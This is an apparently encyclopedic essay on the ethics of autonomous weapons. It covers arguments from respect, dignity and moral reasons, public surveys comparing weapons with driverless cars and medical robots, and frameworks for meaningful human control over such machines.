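Sparrow himself gives a strong reply to the third premise. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 km away rarely knows who is there, and someone who lays a mine cannot know whom it will kill. If these people can respect their enemies, so can an officer who launches an autonomous weapon; otherwise, the argument also condemns much of modern warfare. Sparrow notes that many people are uneasy about mines and anonymous long-range killing, so the comparison does not entirely favour autonomous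 weapons.

The argument from respect is strongest if the robot, rather than the officer who deploys it, does the killing. But Skerker and colleagues doubt that this is possible unless the robot is a full moral agent, in which case it could show the required respect itself. Sparrow grants that at least some planned weapons will have no agency and are better understood as tools.

Sparrow therefore falls back on a second argument, which works even if the weapon is only a tool. What counts as respect depends partly on shared understandings. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, yet it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for the dead person. Sparrow believes most people similarly see sending a robot to kill someone as treating that person "like vermin". He cites a survey that found widespread hostility to the idea.

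People surveyed may oppose autonomous weapons for reasons other than principle, such as a fear that the weapons will malfunction. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country survey, tries to isolate principled opposition. It asked people whether they agreed with three statements, including one that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and left out questions about civilian harm or military effectiveness. But someone who agrees with all three may still be picturing a weapon that makes mistakes, whereas Sparrow's argument depends on people objecting to a weapon they believe is flawless.

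An argument from convention also weakens if the convention changes. If people grew used to autonomous weapons, as they did to long-range artillery, using them might no longer express contempt. Sparrow replies that chemical weapons were also controversial before the world came to regard them as evil in themselves. Skerker and colleagues find the comparison unconvincing because poison gas, napalm and similar weapons cause gratuitous suffering, and an autonomous weapon need not. A missile causes the same injuries whether a person or a machine chose its target. Sparrow still thinks his argument is enough to support a treaty, but admits that it is "(much) weaker than critics of these systems might prefer".

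### The terms on which soldiers face each other

Skerker and colleagues try to give the idea of respect a firmer basis. They start from the traditional doctrine of the moral equality of combatants, under which soldiers on both sides of a war may kill each other without wronging each other. On their account, soldiers who enlist give up the right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war, and in return gain permission to attack them. No one signs such an agreement, but it explains how both armies can do their duty to the people they protect.

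1. A soldier may attack an enemy soldier because the enemy has given up the right not to be attacked.
2. Soldiers give up this right only to those who can have moral duties, which requires an understanding of the value of human life.
3. A machine cannot understand the value of human life, because it has no life of its own to value or lose.
4. An officer cannot pass on the permission to something that could not have received it.
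5. Therefore an officer who leaves the choice of human targets to a machine violates the targets' rights.

Skerker and colleagues compare the officer to an accountant, who may read a client's private papers but may not send them to another firm. By the same reasoning, an officer would wrong enemy soldiers by sending trained dogs, children or sociopathic killers to attack them. An officer who launches a missile from a submarine does not wrong his victims in this way, even if he never sees them, because he can grasp the seriousness of what he is doing.

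An obvious reply is that many soldiers kill without reflection. The Strategy Bridge's *Moral Philosophy as a Force Protection Measure* describes fighters who shut out the horror of killing so successfully that they can no longer see their enemies' humanity. Skerker and colleagues can answer that the capacity to act for moral reasons is what matters, whether or not the soldier uses it. That protects the argument, but it implies that a man is wronged if his killer was incapable of thinking about the value of his life, yet has no complaint if his killer could have thought about it and never did. It is hard to see why an unused capacity should matter so much to the person killed.

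The accountant example can also support the other side. An accountant is not permitted to send the papers to another firm, but is usually permitted to enter the figures into tax software. So the argument depends on whether an autonomous weapon is more like the firm or the software. Skerker and colleagues concede that unsophisticated weapons are tools. Their argument applies to future machines that follow the rules of war at least as well as people do. They think such machines would take over the task of killing without becoming moral agents. The argument therefore gives little reason to object to the loitering munitions that armies have now. It is also unclear why a machine would stop being a tool by getting better at telling soldiers from civilians.

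Many philosophers also reject the first premise. They hold that soldiers who take part in an unjust war thereby lose the right not to be attacked, whoever attacks them. If the victim's guard dog knocks down the knife attacker in the earlier example, he can hardly complain that the dog does not understand the value of human life. If soldiers likewise become liable to attack through their own conduct, it is unclear why they could complain about a machine.

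Skerker and colleagues do not expect to persuade people who reject the moral equality of combatants. They mainly want to explain why so many others find these weapons repugnant, and they suspect that the feeling comes from how soldiers understand their profession. One of the three admits to finding it no worse to be killed by a robot than by a terrorist.

A simpler complaint about fairness is that the machine's owners can kill without risking their own lives, but so can a drone pilot thousands of miles away. MacIntosh (2014), in *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation of the Rule of Law*, adds that if one side is in the right, it would be absurd to require it to give the other a reasonable chance of winning. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, also reject the idea that only the total number of deaths matters, but they defend autonomous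 weapons provided the weapons redistribute risk fairly. A flawless weapon would easily meet that condition for civilians, who would be safer than they are near human soldiers.

### Death by machine and human dignity

The argument from dignity is the most familiar in public debate. Horowitz quotes two of its best-known supporters. The philosopher Peter Asaro writes that "justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes", and the human rights lawyer Christof Heyns writes that decisions over life and death in war "may require compassion and intuition".

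1. Because every human life has intrinsic worth, a person may be killed only if someone who can appreciate that worth has decided on it.
2. A machine cannot appreciate the worth of a life.
3. Therefore leaving the decision to a machine denies the victim's dignity, even when the law permits the killing.

Asaro's view draws on how courts work. Skerker and colleagues report that he understands due process as a right to question the rules and how they apply, and to appeal to human understanding. An objection based on that right is powerful against a machine that sentences people or polices a street, but weaker on a battlefield, because soldiers who fire artillery don't give enemy fighters a hearing either.

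Heyns's point about compassion reveals a problem with even a flawless weapon. A soldier may choose not to shoot a man who is still a lawful target but seems about to surrender. Horowitz notes that a robot would follow its orders and kill him. A weapon that kills only lawful targets could therefore kill more of them than soldiers would. This is a serious drawback, but engineers might reduce it by programming the weapon to hold its fire in doubtful cases. The man would probably not mind being saved by a setting instead of someone's pity.

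Horowitz asks what difference the manner of death makes "once you are dead". Being shot and killed instantly by a machine does not seem worse than being bludgeoned or set on fire by a person. He suspects that the argument romanticises war, which has long been impersonal. The British army had nearly 60,000 casualties on the first day of the Somme in 1916, and American bombers burned much of Tokyo in 1945.

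These examples do not fully answer the argument. Mutilating a corpse is wrong even though it leaves the dead person no worse off. The Somme and Tokyo may also show only that armies have often ignored human dignity. Still, they establish that a human decision does not guarantee respect, so anyone who relies on the dignity argument has to explain why a machine's choice is worse than a general's indifference.

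MacIntosh argues that death at human hands can even be less dignified than death by machine. A victim may have to plead with someone who could show mercy and refuses, or see contempt in the killer's face. Being killed by a machine is more like dying in a natural disaster. Using a machine can also spare a soldier the trauma of killing. Not everyone would prefer to be killed by a machine, though, and most people who die in war never see who killed them.

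His better point is that something can be bad in itself and still be right to do, such as grabbing a hot door handle to escape a fire. He imagines a village that Islamic State fighters are about to overrun, with an automatic sentry gun as its only defence. Nearly everyone would switch the gun on, even if death by machine is undignified for the attackers. The villagers have dignity too, as do the civilians who would survive if a more accurate weapon replaced soldiers.

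### A machine with moral reasons of its own

All four arguments assume that the machine lacks a mind capable of moral understanding. If a future machine had one, it could perhaps act for the right reasons, respect its enemies and have duties towards them. Zárdai (2023), in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, argues that armies should not use such a machine either. To judge as people do, it would need capacities very similar to theirs, probably including conscious experience, and it would be cruel to create such a being solely to kill and be killed.

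Armies also send people to kill and be killed, but a volunteer has had a life outside the army and could have refused to join. A machine made for war would have had no other life, and it could refuse only if its makers gave it a real choice, in which case it might decline to fight. There would also be less reason to build it. Simpson and Müller, summarising Sparrow's earlier work, explain that sending such machines in place of soldiers would bring no moral benefit, because the machines' lives would matter too.

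### An absolute ban or a reason that can be outweighed

Some versions of the arguments support an absolute ban, which would rule out these weapons whatever was at stake. Others support the weaker conclusion that there is always a serious reason against letting a machine decide to kill, but that other reasons can outweigh it. Philosophers call this a *pro tanto* reason. Purves and colleagues defend only the weaker conclusion. They accept that the reason could be outweighed if the weapons were morally significantly better than soldiers, for instance because they made fewer mistakes. Skerker and colleagues likewise do not argue that the weapons should never be used.

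Suppose soldiers clearing a district would kill 100 enemy fighters and ten civilians, while a flawless autonomous weapon would kill the same fighters and no civilians. Under an absolute ban, the army must send the soldiers, and ten more civilians die. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this danger as preserving moral purity while permitting greater actual harm. If the objection to machine decisions can be outweighed, it justifies sending the soldiers only if being killed on a machine's decision is so bad for the 100 lawful targets, who would have died anyway, that it matters more than ten innocent lives. None of the four arguments comes close to showing that it does.

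The village example has the same result, but it does not settle whether states should ban the weapons by treaty. Desperate villagers might also lay mines, and many states have banned anti-personnel mines even though some uses of them would harm no civilians. A treaty can be justified even if it forbids a few acceptable uses, because exceptions are hard to police. The case for a ban then depends largely on how real weapons and armies behave, which the assumption of a flawless weapon leaves out.

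The objection to letting a machine decide to kill makes a practical difference even if it can be outweighed. If a remotely piloted drone could clear the same district with no more deaths, nothing would outweigh the objection, and the army should leave the decision to the pilot.

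## Do the objections to autonomous weapons also rule out driverless cars and medical robots?

Like an autonomous weapon, a driverless car or an implanted defibrillator cannot act for moral reasons. If this is a serious reason not to let a machine choose whom to kill, it may also be a reason not to let one choose when to shock a heart or how much room to give a cyclist. Anyone who objects to the weapon but welcomes the other two machines should be able to name a morally relevant difference between them.

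### How people rate military uses of AI

*Beyond Killer Robots* reports an early 2026 survey in which 9,000 adults in nine countries rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Three uses involved lethal force and three did not. In each group, the AI's role ranged from helping people decide to acting alone. The table gives the average ratings in four of the countries.

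| Use of AI | Lethal force | UK | US | Germany | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | No | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.33 | 5.40 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | No | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.10 | 5.33 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | No | 4.71 | 4.99 | 4.91 | 5.36 |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | Yes | 4.67 | 4.85 | 4.92 | 5.38 |
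| Suggesting ways to attack during combat | Yes | 4.45 | 4.83 | 4.80 | 5.28 |
| Destroying enemy units without human intervention | Yes | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.15 | 5.06 |

In all nine countries, respondents rated the lethal uses lower on average than the non-lethal ones, and rated the system that destroys enemy units on its own lowest. Autonomy mattered more when the use was lethal. In Germany, a lethal system that acts alone scored 0.65 points lower than one that makes suggestions, compared with a gap of 0.19 points for non-lethal systems. But the survey had only one question about each combination, so other differences between the uses may explain part of these gaps.

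Only the British average for the autonomous lethal system fell below 4, the middle of the scale. Americans gave an average of 6.05 out of 7 to the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, yet they gave 4.31 to a system that does this. The question described it as a "defense system", which may have made it more acceptable, and the researchers expect stronger moral opposition to an offensive weapon. People may also hold the principle less firmly than they state it.

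Respondents' general views of AI predicted their answers better than their views on killing by machine did. Support for the six uses taken together was 0.45 points higher for each extra point of belief in AI's benefits, on a 7-point scale, and 0.17 points higher for each extra point of willingness to use military force. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy was almost unrelated to this overall score. It was associated with lower support for the autonomous lethal system, but belief in AI's benefits was about four times as strongly associated with support for that system. Some people's dislike of autonomous weapons may therefore be partly a dislike of AI in general, which would extend to driverless cars.

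### Experiments on driving, parole, medicine and war

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, compared military and civilian decisions more directly. They recruited people online in the United States and Canada, about 240 for most experiments, and told each participant that either a human or a computer would make a particular decision. Participants then rated how acceptable this was from 1 to 5.

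| Decision | Human decides | Computer decides | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death decisions while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.53 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Whether to operate on a child, who then dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.90 |
| Whether to operate on a child, who then recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.72 |
| Whether to launch a drone strike, which misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.28 |

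In the medical story, a boy hit by a car will probably be paralysed for life. A new operation could cure him but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. The computer decides whether to operate but does not perform the operation, so the experiment provides little evidence about surgical robots.

Participants preferred the human for every decision. The computer that ordered a drone strike got the lowest rating, but the gap between human and computer was larger for driving. These ratings suggest that many people have a moral aversion to driverless cars comparable to their aversion to autonomous weapons, at least when a question draws attention to life-and-death decisions. Purves and colleagues wrote in 2015 that most people have no such aversion to driverless cars. The comparison between decisions is rough because different people rated each one and the stories varied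 in other ways. Few people had ridden in a driverless car in 2018, so attitudes may have changed since.

Better outcomes did not remove the aversion. In another experiment, some participants read that the missile had killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to bystanders. They rated both the colonel and the computer higher than participants who read about the dead children did, but the gap between the two ratings did not shrink significantly.

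Evidence that a computer was more skilled than a doctor made people more willing to let it decide only when they could compare the two. Bigman and Gray asked some participants to choose between a doctor and a computer. When the decisions of both turned out well 75% of the time, 7% chose the computer. When the computer's success rate was 95%, 72% chose it. But among participants who rated only the doctor or only the computer, the higher success rate made no significant difference.

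More people wanted the computer to advise than to decide. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about the boy's operation, 64 chose the doctor with advice from the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone and four chose the computer alone.

People seem to object partly because they think computers lack the mental abilities such decisions require. Participants rated computers as less able to think than people and almost unable to feel, and these ratings statistically accounted for much of the gap in acceptability. Participants also found it less acceptable for a human colonel to order a strike if the story described him as poor at thinking or feeling. Yet a computer that spoke expressively and claimed to have emotions was not significantly more acceptable than one with a flat voice.

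Such results can help a government predict what the public will resist, but they can't show that the resistance is justified. Someone who rejects a computer's decision despite a good outcome may believe that only people should make such decisions, or may reasonably doubt that one success proves the computer reliable. The different answers about success rates suggest that many participants had no settled view. The side-by-side choice probably deserves more weight, since a hospital considering such a computer has to compare it with a doctor.

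### Dombrovszki's charge of a double standard

Dombrovszki (2021) argues in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* that almost every objection to autonomous weapons also applies to driverless cars. Philosophers tend to treat these objections as decisive against weapons but as problems to solve for cars. Dombrovszki considers this a double standard and concludes that we should welcome both technologies or reject both, unless someone finds a morally relevant difference between them.

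Dombrovszki first considers malfunction, hacking and theft. A hacked weapon could kill the wrong people, but so could a hacked car if it were driven into a crowd, and connecting cars to city-wide networks would create more openings for attack. He thinks weapons may be safer than cars because they would operate only in militarised zones, where a fault would mostly harm combatants. This is too optimistic, since armies often fight in towns full of civilians.

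Dombrovszki makes a similar comparison for recognition. A car in a city has to interpret a police officer's hand signals and allow for drivers who break the rules and pedestrians who are where they should not be. He doubts that this is any easier than telling a civilian from a uniformed, armed combatant. However, many fighters wear no uniform, so his example is the easy case. He also concedes that his comparison is speculative, and that only experience could show whether cars or weapons would reduce harm.

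Since 2021, the evidence for driverless cars has become much better than the evidence for autonomous weapons. Waymo's driverless taxis have a long public record and injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, while armies have published nothing comparable about autonomous weapons. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* requires such weapons to do better than the average soldier, much as regulators can compare cars with the average driver, but outsiders cannot check whether a weapon meets that standard. Trusting the cars more than the weapons is therefore no longer a double standard.

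Dombrovszki's case is stronger on responsibility. If nobody can fairly be held responsible for a weapon's mistake because its designers and commander could not foresee it, the same may be true when a driverless car makes a mistake that its designers and owner could not foresee. A surgical robot with a learned policy could raise the same problem.

An objection that applies to both autonomous weapons and driverless cars may still rule out only one of them. A drug's side effects may be acceptable in treating cancer but not in treating a headache. Similarly, the risk of hacking counts against both cars and weapons, but the benefits might outweigh it for only one of them.

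Dombrovszki uses a different comparison to answer the worry that autonomous weapons would make states more willing to go to war. He points out that gunpowder, steamships and nuclear weapons also gave some armies a temporary advantage, so anyone who objects for this reason should object to nearly all new military technology. But an objection can be sound even if it applies to many technologies. Autonomous weapons could also share one fault with driverless cars and another with gunpowder, and be worse than either because they have both.

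### Are cars different because they are not built to kill?

Purves and colleagues recognised that their right-reasons objection might also rule out driverless cars. As Dombrovszki reports, they reply first that cars have a peaceful purpose and do not make lethal choices in everyday operation, and second that cars face such choices rarely, whereas weapons would make them continually. If both replies fail, they are willing to accept that the objection applies to cars too, because they think any machine that makes morally serious decisions should meet a high standard.

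Dombrovszki answers the point about frequency by arguing that combatants are legitimate targets, so only accidental killings of non-combatants should count. He thinks that, by that measure, weapons would be only slightly worse than cars. This assumes what he needs to prove, because the right-reasons objection is that a machine should not decide to kill even a legitimate target. His argument is stronger when he asks how many lethal decisions a machine may make before it becomes unacceptable, since Purves and colleagues give no number.

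He accepts that purpose is a real difference and suspects that it explains most of the hostility to autonomous weapons. But he thinks the hostility is often mistaken. A state may use weapons in a just war of defence, and fighting an unjust war is wrong whichever weapons the state uses. In a just war, the purpose of an autonomous weapon may be to protect civilians and bring peace sooner.

Like other critics of the objection, Dombrovszki thinks the commander's intention is enough. He adds that armies want machines without moral feelings because they follow orders precisely, so the likeness to a sociopathic soldier is "not a bug, but a feature". That explains why armies would build such a weapon, but opponents of these weapons object to wanting a soldier like that at all.

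### Testing the differences

Purpose and frequency are only two of the differences that might justify treating these machines differently.

| | Defibrillator | Surgical robot | Driverless car | Weapon that attacks people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep the wearer alive | Treat the patient | Transport people | Kill or disable enemies |
| Choices that could kill | Whenever it detects a dangerous rhythm | At some steps of an operation | Small risks constantly, unavoidable crashes rarely | In every attack |
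| Consent of those at risk | Usually | Usually | Passengers only | No |
| Benefit to those at risk | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is safer than human drivers | None for targets, possible for civilians |
| A death is | A failure | A failure | A side effect | Often the aim |
| Opponent who adapts | None | None | Occasional hackers or vandals | The enemy |
| Ease of misuse | Low | Low | Moderate | High |

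Because their purposes differ, a car that gets better at its task kills fewer people, while a weapon that gets better at attacking people kills its targets more reliably. Dombrovszki is right that such a weapon may ultimately save civilians, but it does so by killing someone else, whereas a car can save lives without anyone dying. A good purpose does not make a machine safe, though, and a badly designed surgical robot could kill more patients than a well-designed weapon kills civilians.

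The frequency of lethal choices matters less. An insulin pump adjusts its dose hundreds of times a day, and a serious error could kill its user. A sentry gun on a quiet border might fire once in ten years, yet most people would find the gun more troubling. Frequent choices create more opportunities for error and, if each choice is wrong in itself, more wrongs, but frequency doesn't explain why a single choice would be wrong.

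Consent distinguishes most medical devices from weapons, but it does not distinguish driverless cars from them, because pedestrians have not agreed to the risk from cars. Skerker and colleagues hold that soldiers, by enlisting, at least give up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers. If consent were the only relevant difference, driverless cars would be more like weapons than like most medical devices.

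Whether a machine benefits the people it puts at risk explains more of the difference between cars and weapons. Pedestrians gain from cars that are safer than human drivers, and civilians near a battle could also gain from an autonomous weapon that killed fewer of them than soldiers would. For bystanders, the difference therefore depends partly on evidence that such weapons kill fewer civilians, which armies might one day provide. But the people the weapon targets would not benefit, however accurate it became.

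Much of a weapon's benefit goes to the side that uses it. Bradley Strawser, one of the philosophers behind the right-reasons objection, has argued that drones are justified in a just war because they keep soldiers out of unnecessary danger, according to the Blog of the APA. He says the same of spears, guns, tanks and planes. That is a good reason for an army to want such weapons, but not for the people it attacks to accept them.

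It also matters whether a death is an aim or a side effect. A weapon does its job by killing or disabling soldiers, whereas a pedestrian's death does nothing to help a car complete its journey. Many philosophers accept the bombing of an arms factory even if it will foreseeably kill a few civilians nearby, but condemn a raid that kills the same number in order to terrify the population. If a car's software steered into a cyclist because a body would slow the car gently, the cyclist's death would not be a mere side effect either. A car that brakes too late, or hits one person because the only other path leads to three, does not use anyone in this way.

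Autonomous weapons can be used to kill people deliberately, while driverless cars only put people at risk. This difference alone doesn't show that machines must not kill, since human soldiers may deliberately kill enemy combatants. But the two acts need different justifications. Deliberate killing usually has to be justified by the victim's liability to be killed, a reason that critics doubt a machine can understand. Imposing a risk on everyone who uses a road requires that the risk be low, fairly shared and worth taking, which a public body can judge before any car sets out. The objections about reasons and respect therefore have much more force against a weapon that selects people as targets than against a car.

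A machine is harder to test when its opponent adapts. Dombrovszki acknowledges that camouflage and mimicry are common in war, but claims that everyone has an interest in a clear distinction between combatants and civilians. Civilians do, but a fighter who can hide among them often gains by blurring it. Most people on a road want a car to recognise them, so last year's record is a fair guide to next year's if the software stays the same. A defibrillator has no opponent trying to fool it. A weapon's record may stop being a useful guide as soon as the enemy learns how to fool the weapon.

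Weapons are also easier to misuse. A murderer would have to tamper with a surgical robot, and could then kill only one patient at a time. A hijacked car could kill a crowd, but most people who own one use it for transport. An autonomous weapon is already built to attack people, so someone could misuse it just by acquiring it or changing the description of its targets.

Dombrovszki replies that moral theory has to assume people will generally follow its rules. He notes that attackers have used the nerve agents sarin and VX despite an international ban, and that nobody considers the ban a mistake for that reason. This shows that a rule can be right even if some people break it, but not that governments should ignore likely misuse when they decide which machines to allow. They already take misuse into account when they regulate explosives.

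### A gun that shoots down only missiles

Few people object to a ship's gun that destroys only incoming missiles, even though it is an autonomous weapon. It is made to destroy things, it may fire without anyone's approval, and it faces an enemy who designs missiles to get past it. If those features were enough to make an autonomous weapon wrong, this gun would be wrong too.

The gun does not target people. It can do its job perfectly without killing anyone, and many of the people its mistakes endanger are members of the crew it protects. The right-reasons objection applies to it no more than to a car, because it does not decide to kill.

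The verdict changes if the gun fires at an aircraft with a crew. The radar, software and shells may be the same, but now people die when the gun hits its target. If a commander deliberately set the gun to attack crewed aircraft, the deaths are hardly an accident, as with a weapon that sinks a crewed warship. If the gun shoots down a crewed aircraft by mistake, as a Patriot battery did in 2003, the main question is how reliable the weapon is.

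Like a driverless car, a similar gun that defends a city can endanger people who never agreed to the risk. Debris may fall on residents, but they have reason to accept the gun if the missiles it stops would have done them more harm.

The lethal system in *Beyond Killer Robots* was defensive too, but it destroyed "enemy units", which normally include people. The researchers did not ask about a system that destroys only missiles, so the low ratings are not evidence that the public opposes one.

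### Decisions that call for moral receptiveness

The philosopher Linda Eggert compares kinds of decisions as well as kinds of machines. In her view, some decisions should be difficult because they involve a real conflict between values or between people's rights. They call for an agent with what she calls moral receptiveness, which means that it can recognise the conflict as a moral one, reason about unfamiliar situations, and care about getting the answer right.

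Eggert compares criminal sentencing with sorting recycling. Defendants have an interest in being judged by someone who can understand what is at stake, and this may be reason enough to keep machines from passing sentence. People have no similar interest in who sorts their recycling, as long as it is sorted accurately. Eggert leaves open where to draw the line, but suggests that this receptiveness matters most when a decision is about what is just or sacrifices an innocent person's rights to prevent something worse.

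By this test, most of a defibrillator's work resembles sorting. The wearer has already chosen to stay alive, and the device only has to recognise a dangerous rhythm. If the wearer is dying and may no longer want shocks, there is a moral conflict, and a person has to decide what to do. Similarly, a surgical robot that mills bone to an approved plan has no conflict to resolve. If it finds an unexpected tumour that the patient has not agreed to have removed, a surgeon should decide what to do.

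In an unavoidable crash, a driverless car may have to sacrifice an innocent person, and it cannot weigh anyone's rights when it does. But a human driver with half a second to react cannot weigh them either. People with the necessary receptiveness can consider the conflict in advance, when they write the car's rules. This is much harder with a weapon, because the facts that proportionality depends on can change after launch.

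Eggert also argues that machines should not simply follow the rules that apply to people. A soldier who kills an innocent person under extreme pressure may have an excuse, but a machine can't, so she thinks autonomous weapons should meet a stricter standard than soldiers. This argument is open to doubt, because an excuse reduces the soldier's blame without making the killing permissible. Her claim that cars and weapons need different rules is more convincing. A car should be designed to reduce harm to everyone, whereas a weapon may attack only people who are liable to be attacked.

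Receptiveness matters even if a machine decides as well as a good judge would, partly because an agent that cannot recognise a moral conflict is more likely to go wrong in an unfamiliar case. Eggert believes that we also owe it to one another to entrust moral judgments only to agents capable of wanting to do the right thing. She notes that we would not appoint a psychopath as a judge even if he knew the law. She treats this as a *pro tanto* reason, so saving enough civilian lives could outweigh it.

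## What must a human still control?

Eggert's argument implies that people should keep the decisions that involve a moral conflict, but a person can keep a decision in name only. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but if he doesn't know why the light came on, the machine has in effect made the choice. Campaigners and many governments therefore ask for *meaningful* human control, which is human influence over a machine's action that is informed, timely and effective enough to guide the action and to justify holding someone responsible for it.

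### From weapons to cars and surgery

The idea of meaningful human control has no single inventor, but a British campaign group called Article 36 did most to spread it, according to *Human-controllable AI* (2025). From 2013 the group argued that people should have such control over each individual attack. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini explain that the phrase appealed even to governments that opposed a ban on autonomous weapons because it is easy to understand and vague enough for states with different aims to support. It also let diplomats discuss how much control people should have over any weapon, instead of arguing about where automation ends and autonomy begins.

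The same vagueness left engineers not knowing what to build. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to turn the phrase into design requirements. They also applied it beyond weapons, because road accidents and medical care can affect people's lives as much as military operations do. Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019) adapted it to surgery in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*. In *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, Battaglia (2026) calls the concept indispensable for judging driverless cars and surgical robots as well as weapons.

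### Delegation and abdication

Well before the weapons debate, philosophers were asking how much authority people may give to computers. In *Computers in control* (1999), Kuflik argued that it can be reasonable to defer to greater expertise, whether a human or a computer has it, but that people cannot reasonably give up "background-oversight" responsibility. They must check from time to time that the computer still does what they authorised it to do, and be ready to withdraw its authority if it does not. Kuflik also warned that people who rely on a program for so long that they lose touch with the experience behind its design will magnify their own fallibility.

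By this test, someone who accepts an implanted defibrillator is delegating, because a doctor can review the shocks it has given, change its settings or turn off its treatment. It becomes abdication if nobody reconsiders the device when its wearer is dying. Using driverless taxis can also count as delegation, as long as somebody monitors them and can restrict them, as California did when it barred Waymo from its freeways.

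Periodic review works best when a machine makes many decisions and no single mistake does much damage. It suits an insulin pump better than a weapon. An officer who learns after a week that a weapon has been attacking ambulances can withdraw its authority, but can't undo the deaths it has caused. When a single mistake can do that much damage, people have to control either the individual decision or the conditions in which the machine makes it.

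### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their actions. It holds that a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may see that he ought to help someone in the street and still be unable to go out, so his behaviour does not respond to his reasons. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision, because she chose to rely on the coin.

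When a person acts through a machine, the machine becomes part of the process that leads to the action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore apply versions of both requirements, which they call tracking and tracing, to the machine and its users together.

*Tracking* means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts on which those reasons depend. They borrow the term from Robert Nozick, who held that people know something only if their belief would have been different had the facts been different. Take the reason not to attack a place where there are children. A weapon tracks it if three things are true:

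1. If children were present, the weapon would detect them.
2. If no children were present, it would not report any.
3. If it detected children, it would hold its fire.

A good record does not prove these statements, because they are about what would happen in other circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe image software that distinguished wolves from huskies without a mistake. Researchers then noticed that it was relying on snow, which was in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

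*Tracing* means that at least one person who designs or uses the machine understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. They need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink before driving.

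The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose a weapon's programmers know exactly where it fails but assume that only the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility, but they have too little training and overestimate the weapon. Everyone has acted in good faith, but nobody has meaningful control of the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can meet the tracing condition at present. To meet it, a general would have to judge before each launch the weapon's accuracy, its ability to follow the law in that particular place, its resistance to hacking, the training of its operators, and whether anyone could switch it off in time.

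On this account, watching a machine is neither necessary nor sufficient for controlling it. A defibrillator tracks its wearer's wish to stay alive even while the wearer sleeps. A car that drives itself until it meets a difficult situation has a driver present throughout, but the driver may not understand the car's limits or be paying attention. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, applies the tracking condition to such cars, for example Teslas with Autopilot.

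Designers can also improve tracking by changing a machine's surroundings. A car that handles cyclists badly could stay under meaningful control in a lane that cyclists cannot enter. This is often cheaper than improving the software. Navies in effect do the same when they use automatic guns on the open sea.

The account leaves open whose reasons a machine should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say cars should track traffic laws and some unwritten conventions of the road rather than the habits of individual drivers. But a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions, because the weapon does what he wants and he understands it. They accept this result because they think control is necessary but not sufficient for a machine to behave well. A government that requires meaningful human control would therefore still need the laws of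 war.

### Three jobs for the person in control

Amoroso and Tamburrini reach their requirements from the objections to autonomous weapons. They give the human three jobs:

- As a safeguard against failure, a person prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm. Image software has mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles in tests designed to fool it. A weapon that outperforms soldiers on average could still make errors that any soldier would catch.
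- As the bearer of accountability, a person knows enough and decides enough to be criminally responsible if the weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime.
- As a moral agent, a person makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

They insist that a human do all three jobs in every case. The requirement is easiest to dispute for the moral agent's job, which depends on the argument from dignity. Anyone who thinks that saving enough civilians can outweigh that argument will want an exception for this job too.

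The jobs are the same for every weapon, but the control needed to do them varies. Amoroso and Tamburrini want rules that set the level of control according to what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. "What" includes whether it defends or attacks, whether people chose the targets in advance, and whether there are people in them. "Where" mainly covers whether civilians are present and how quickly the scene can change. "How" covers features that make a weapon less predictable, such as learned behaviour, operating in a swarm, or circling for hours in search of a target. The levels in the table come from their *Filling the Empty Box*, which adapts a scale by Noel Sharkey.

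| Level | What the human does | Where they would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| L2 | Chooses among targets that a program suggests | Everywhere |
| L3 | Approves or rejects a target that a program has selected | Targets planned in advance, or places without civilians |
| L4 | Watches and can veto | Defence against objects such as shells and missiles |
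| L5 | Sets the mission and takes no further part | Nowhere, unless the limits are extremely narrow |

L1 and L2 are the default levels of human control, and a weapon may operate with less control only if states have agreed on an exception for it. The default also covers weapons that nobody has thought of yet. If states accepted the default and then deadlocked over an exception, people would keep the higher level of control, but the military powers show little sign of accepting it.

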